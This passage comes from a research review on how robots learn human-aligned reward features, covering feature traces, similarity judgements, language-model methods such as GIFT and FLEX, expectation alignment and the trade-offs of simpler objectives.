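The first term measures how closely weighted sums of the robot's features can reproduce the person's features across all situations, where the matrix F holds the best weights. A difference in units therefore doesn't lower the score. The second term subtracts λ for each dimension of the robot's representation. Suppose the robot lacks one of the person's features, and the best reconstruction from its other features leaves a total squared error of 5. With λ = 1, adding the feature raises the score by 4. Adding a feature for lorries, which she doesn't use and which doesn't help reconstruct any of her features, lowers the score by 1.

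These terms reflect the requirements that a representation be complete and free of irrelevant aspects. Bobu and colleagues add that people should be able to provide the representation quickly and easily, and that it should be explainable. They restrict F to weighted sums because a robot might need a great many labelled examples to learn a more complicated translation. Once the robot has a good F, it can label situations with its estimates of a person's features and show them to her so she can check the estimates.

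The score is not symmetric between robot and person. If a car uses closeness, delay and braking, and its passenger uses only closeness and delay, the car can reproduce both of her features exactly. The first term is then zero, and the only penalty is λ for braking, even though this mismatch can make her infer the wrong trade-off. Similarly, setting Fᵀ = A perfectly reproduces the view of the learner in Haug and colleagues' theorems, who sees Aφ, even when her teaching risk is 1. A high score therefore means that a robot has the features it needs to learn from a person, but not that the person has the features she needs to understand the robot.

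Nobody can compute the score directly, because φ_H is in the person's head. Researchers have looked for kinds of input that reveal parts of φ_H.

### Teaching a feature by moving the robot

Merker and colleagues' robot asks about neglected features that it can already measure. A robot that lacks a feature has to learn it first. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) introduces a type of input for this purpose, called the feature trace.

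Suppose a robot arm is carrying a mug over a laptop. Its owner pushes the arm away, and the robot detects that none of its features explains the push. It then prompts her for traces, movements that start where the missing feature is strong and end where it is absent. She holds the arm above the laptop and moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance, then repeats this in other directions and from other heights.

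A few traces provide a lot of data. The feature should weaken all the way along a trace, so every earlier state should have a higher value than every later one. A trace of 39 states, the average in the experiments, contains 741 such pairs. Ten traces of that length give 7,410 comparisons. Another 90 pair the starting points with each other and the end points with each other, since the points in each group should have about the same value. A small neural network then learns from these comparisons to map raw positions to a number between 0 and 1. The training treats each comparison as probable rather than certain, because people's hands are unsteady.

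The robot adds the new feature, which it learned from the traces, to its objective with a weight of zero. It then goes back to the push it couldn't explain, uses it to adjust how much the feature counts, and plans a new route.

The researchers tested the feature-trace method on a real robot arm in three tasks. In each, the robot knew one relevant feature and one irrelevant feature, but lacked a second relevant one. They compared the method with a neural network that learned a reward from full demonstrations. The network also had access to the known features, and its demonstrations were longer than the traces, averaging 61 states. The feature-trace method came closer to the true reward at every amount of data and planned better routes between 100 random pairs of start and goal positions.

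An expert provided those traces. Twelve people who were new to the method then each taught three features in a simulator, with ten traces per feature. Their features were much closer in quality to the expert's than to random ones, and rewards built from them still beat the network trained on expert demonstrations. However, all 12 had a technical background, the researchers told them which features to teach, and an expert supplied the corrections that set the weights. Someone who pushes a robot arm away on impulse may find it harder to work out what she was correcting. Bobu and colleagues also expect people to struggle with abstract features such as comfort.

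Even a well-taught feature may differ from the one the person has in mind. The most complex feature in the experiments penalised collisions with two objects and, more mildly, passing between them. The network learned its general shape but not the detail. A robot and its owner could then use the same name for a feature they measure differently. The network also had trouble when given both positions and orientations, because it picked up accidental correlations between them. The researchers reported results for networks given only one or the other, so an engineer still had to decide which kind of measurement each feature depended on.

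In the journal version, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), the person teaches the robot each feature separately, without waiting for something to go wrong, and then gives demonstrations that show how to combine them.

### Asking which behaviours look alike

Feature traces require a person to know which feature she is teaching. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) give people the easier task of picking the two most similar trajectories from a set of three. The robot uses the answers to learn a representation with few dimensions in which trajectories that people find similar lie close together. It can then learn a reward in terms of those dimensions.

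For example, suppose trajectories A and B keep a mug upright along different routes, while C follows the same route as A but tilts the mug. A person who says A and B are the most similar finds the tilt more noticeable than the route. Her answer doesn't reveal whether she wants the mug upright, so the robot can use the same representation to learn the preferences of different people on different tasks.

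According to the review by Bobu and colleagues, the representation learned from similarity judgements was better aligned in most comparisons than either the raw observations or a representation that a network had learned without human help. It did poorly when people gave too few judgements. The representation learned without human help did better than the raw observations if it happened to separate the relevant aspects, and significantly worse if it didn't.

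The dimensions have no names, though, so a car that used them couldn't tell its passenger which one led to a manoeuvre. Similarity judgements can also pass people's blind spots on to the robot. If two rides differ only in how hard the car brakes, and people watching them on video don't notice, they will judge the rides to be alike. The robot may then learn a representation that barely reflects braking.

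### Using language models to propose features

People can name a feature directly in words, and a language model can fill in what a short instruction leaves out. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses instructions to help the robot mask the parts of its state that don't matter for the task. Giving the instruction to the reward network as an extra input was not enough, because the network could still learn spurious correlations.

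Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026), in *GIFT*, use a language model to carry a learned reward over to objects the robot has never seen. If a person packs a paintbrush for an art class, the robot may learn only to pack paintbrushes. Faced with new objects, a system that goes by appearance might pick a dish scrubber, and one that goes by names might pick a toothbrush. GIFT works as follows:

1. The robot collects the person's demonstrations, along with reference trajectories in the same scenes, such as the shortest path.
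2. A language model, GPT-4o, receives the feature values along both sets of trajectories and a description of each feature. It writes a short statement of the intent that separates them, such as "pack art supplies".
3. In a new scene, the model judges whether each object is relevant to that intent. It matches a relevant object, such as modelling clay, to the training object with the same role, here the paintbrush. It labels the others as distractors.
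4. The robot scores its options with the original reward, as if the clay were a paintbrush.

The weights and features never change. Amin and colleagues tested GIFT with simulated preferences in four tasks and more than 50 unseen objects. They measured how often the reward predicted which of two trajectories the person would prefer. GIFT improved on the next best method by 20% in packing a backpack and filling a drawer, and by 7% in placing a mug and sweeping up a spill. The alternatives matched objects by appearance, by verbal description, or with the same language model but no statement of intent. On a real robot arm, GIFT also favoured the clay and, in a task about storing valuables, a phone.

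A person could read the statement of intent and correct it, which they can't do with a list of unnamed dimensions. Amin and colleagues didn't test this. Correction may well be necessary, because the language model can choose the wrong level of generality. For example, someone who keeps coffee away from a laptop may be protecting electronics or anything expensive. The robot doesn't estimate its confidence in the intent or decline to act when that confidence is low. A new object also takes the place of an old one and is given the same importance, so a robot that treats a cheap calculator as a laptop will make the same detour around both.

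*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, which lets a person edit the features by typing corrections. Suppose someone watching the robot arm types "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model first checks whether the current features cover this complaint. If they don't, it names a new feature and writes the code to compute it. It then infers a broader intention, such as protecting electronics, and widens any feature that is too narrow. Finally, it checks each feature and removes those that no longer seem relevant, such as distance to a wooden bowl. The robot learns the features' weights from demonstrations.

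The researchers compared FLEX with more limited editing methods in small grid worlds. A score of 1 means the robot behaves optimally, and 0 means it does as badly as possible.

| How the robot edits its features | One is missing | One is too narrow | One is irrelevant | All three faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only adds features | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Starts with a long list and only removes | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
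| Asks the language model for a new list in one step | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Adds, widens and removes (FLEX) | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

An irrelevant feature by itself worsened the score of the method that only adds features by just 0.05. The harm was greater when the robot also lacked a relevant feature, and the same method scored 0.59. In simulated sequences of five corrections to a robot arm, the alternatives to FLEX got worse with more corrections, partly because they had picked up spurious features. FLEX learned the right reward after one or two corrections and kept it. All of the methods used GPT-4o, and a newer language model might do better when asked for a whole list in one step.

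In one study, 12 participants typed their own corrections. They rated FLEX significantly higher than the method that only adds features on task performance, understanding their intent and avoiding unintended consequences. The difference from the method that only removes features was significant only for understanding intent. Participants had unusually clear information because the researchers told them which preference to teach and showed them the ideal trajectory next to the current one, whereas a person at home has to notice the fault and work out its cause.

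FLEX also relies on the language model's common sense, which works for widely shared preferences but not for unusual ones. It uses corrections only to decide which features count. If someone types "Stay even further away from the laptop", FLEX doesn't use "even further" to adjust the weight on distance from the laptop.

### One dial for many features

Huang's thesis proposes leaving the objective as detailed as it needs to be and giving the passenger a simpler control, such as a dial that runs from efficient to defensive. Each position would stand for a complete set of weights. The car could use well-chosen examples to show how it drives at different settings, and the passenger would pick the setting she finds most comfortable without needing to know the features. Huang mentions this as a future use of the teaching method and didn't build or test it.

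The dial hides most of the trade-offs, because an objective with five weights has four independent ratios and the dial sets them all at once. Suppose a car penalises closeness, delay and braking, and turning the dial from efficient to defensive raises the weight on closeness from 1 to 4 while the others stay at 1. In one scene, merging in front has a closeness of 2, while merging behind has a delay of 1 and braking of 3. On the efficient setting, the penalties are 2 for merging in front and 4 for merging behind, so the car merges in front. On the defensive setting, they are 8 and 4, so it brakes hard and merges behind.

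A passenger who dislikes hard braking might reasonably turn the dial to defensive, but in this scene that would make the car brake hard. A second dial for gentleness would help. If it raised the weight on braking to 4, merging behind would have a penalty of 13 and the car would merge in front again. She would then discover that a wide gap and a gentle ride conflict here, which the single dial concealed. Each further dial would reveal another trade-off, until she was adjusting the full list of weights.

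A label such as "defensive" can also lead people to expect the car to be cautious about everything, including cyclists and sharp bends, when the dial may affect only the gap to other cars. Example drives would correct this only if they included situations where the passenger expects caution and the car shows none.

### When the person is wrong about what the robot can do

An objective built from recognisable features may still not produce the behaviour its author has in mind. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) start from the idea that a person writes a reward by imagining what the robot will do with it. She chooses one that, in her own model of the robot, would lead to the outcomes she has in mind. The robot then optimises that reward in a world that may work differently from her model.

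Mechergui and Sreedharan give an example in which a robot can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe state, and either ends the task. The supervisor wants the safe state but is mistaken about which switch leads to it. She writes a reward that favours the switch she believes is safe, so the robot presses it and reaches the unsafe state. A reward that favoured the other switch would produce the right outcome, but she would reject it because in her model that switch leads to the unsafe state. No single reward satisfies her expectations in both her model and the robot's. They conclude that in such cases there is no "true" reward for the robot to recover.

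The example depends on rewarding the robot for pressing a switch. If the supervisor could reward it for reaching the safe state instead, the same reward would work in both models, and the robot would press the switch that actually leads to that state. Mechergui and Sreedharan do attach rewards to states in their experiments.

Rewarding outcomes doesn't remove the practical problem, because a person has no reason to penalise an outcome she considers impossible. If she thinks a robot can't get onto the table, she won't write a penalty for it, and a robot that can get onto the table may take that route. For the same reason, asking her to list everything the robot should avoid would not be enough.

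Their framework treats the written reward as evidence of the person's expectations. An expectation is a limit on how often the robot visits certain states. For example, she may expect it never to visit a forbidden state and to reach a goal state at least sometimes. A reward is adequate to the person if every policy she thinks the robot might choose would meet her expectations in her model. It is misspecified if at least one policy that is optimal in the robot's model would violate any of those expectations.

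The proposed algorithm takes as input the written reward, the person's model and the robot's model. Suppose someone rewards a robot for reaching her desk quickly, and she believes that the only short route is through the hallway. The algorithm first finds the states that the best policies visit in her model. All of these policies pass through the hallway and reach the desk, so it lists both as states she may require. None crosses the rug or the table, so it lists those as states she may want the robot to avoid. Both lists are deliberately broad, so they include places she doesn't care about.

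The algorithm then looks for a policy in the robot's model that visits everything on the first list and nothing on the second. If a box blocks the hallway, no such policy exists. The algorithm finds the policy with the smallest violations and asks her about the states involved, for example whether the robot needs to go through the hallway or avoid the rug. She answers no to both, and the robot crosses the rug. If she had insisted on the hallway, the robot would have detected that it couldn't meet her expectations.

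Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm in five kinds of grid world. In one, the person doesn't know that the robot can use a movable walkway, and in another she is wrong about where the obstacles are. The algorithm asked an average of 1.4 to about 14 questions, with the most in a walkway grid of 121 squares. The slowest case took under four minutes on average. A competing method that also asks questions solved none of the problems within 30 minutes. A simplified version of inverse reward design, which treats the written reward as a clue to the true one, took less than a second but violated between about one and six expectations on average. It couldn't ask questions, so the comparison mostly shows the value of asking.

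The algorithm's guarantee that it never violates an expectation assumes that the robot knows the person's model in advance and that the person always answers correctly, as the simulated person did. A real person may not know whether she minds the robot crossing a particular square until she sees it happen. Obtaining her model is also at least as hard as finding out which features she attends to, because the model includes everything she believes about how the robot's actions work.

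### What a simpler objective costs

An objective can match people's features and still omit something that affects them. Suppose designers remove braking from a car's objective because passengers who watch clips of the car never mention braking. In the scene from the dial example, the car then compares 2 units of closeness if it merges in front with 1 unit of delay if it merges behind, so it merges behind and brakes hard. A passenger who thinks only about closeness and delay correctly predicts the merge, but the braking throws her against her seat belt. If the objective had included braking at a weight of 1, the car would have merged in front, which would have surprised her but given her a gentler ride.

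If designers build an objective from the features people recognise on a screen, they may leave out the features that matter most on the road, such as braking. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that an optimiser can push an omitted attribute to its minimum, so omitting one may do much more harm than its small role in people's explanations would suggest.

A richer representation keeps more of what matters but is harder to learn from and to explain. The review by Bobu and colleagues compares four kinds:

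| Representation | What it captures | Size | Who can interpret it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw observations | Everything the sensors record | Very large | Nobody |
| Set of named features | May omit relevant features, but designers can add them | Grows with each feature | Users and designers |
| Embedding (numbers that a network learns together) | May omit relevant aspects, less often if people supervise the learning | Small | Perhaps the designer |
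| Graph of objects and their relations | May omit objects or relations | Relations can grow with the square of the number of objects | Users and designers |

The review concludes that better structure gives better alignment but always requires more human effort, whether people spend it on teaching features, designing training tasks or collecting data. The few measurements in the review support part of this. Sets of features that people taught one at a time had a third of the alignment error of raw observations. But when the learned features were noisy, the error was about the same as with raw observations, despite the effort of teaching them. Another study in the review found that embeddings trained with human task data were up to 60% better aligned than raw observations.

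A designer isn't limited to the features a person already uses. Bobu and colleagues suggest that learning could go in both directions. The robot would first learn the person's representation, then show her what her representation lacks, such as a useful tool that only the robot can see. For the car, this would mean keeping braking in the objective and teaching the passenger about it.

How much each extra feature reduces a robot's predictability is unknown. The experiments with feature traces, GIFT and FLEX measured how well robots learned what people wanted or how people rated the robots, but none tested how well people could predict the robot afterwards. A driving study could measure the trade-off by giving one group of passengers a car whose reward penalises braking and another a car whose reward doesn't, then comparing how well passengers predict each car and how comfortable they find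 the ride.
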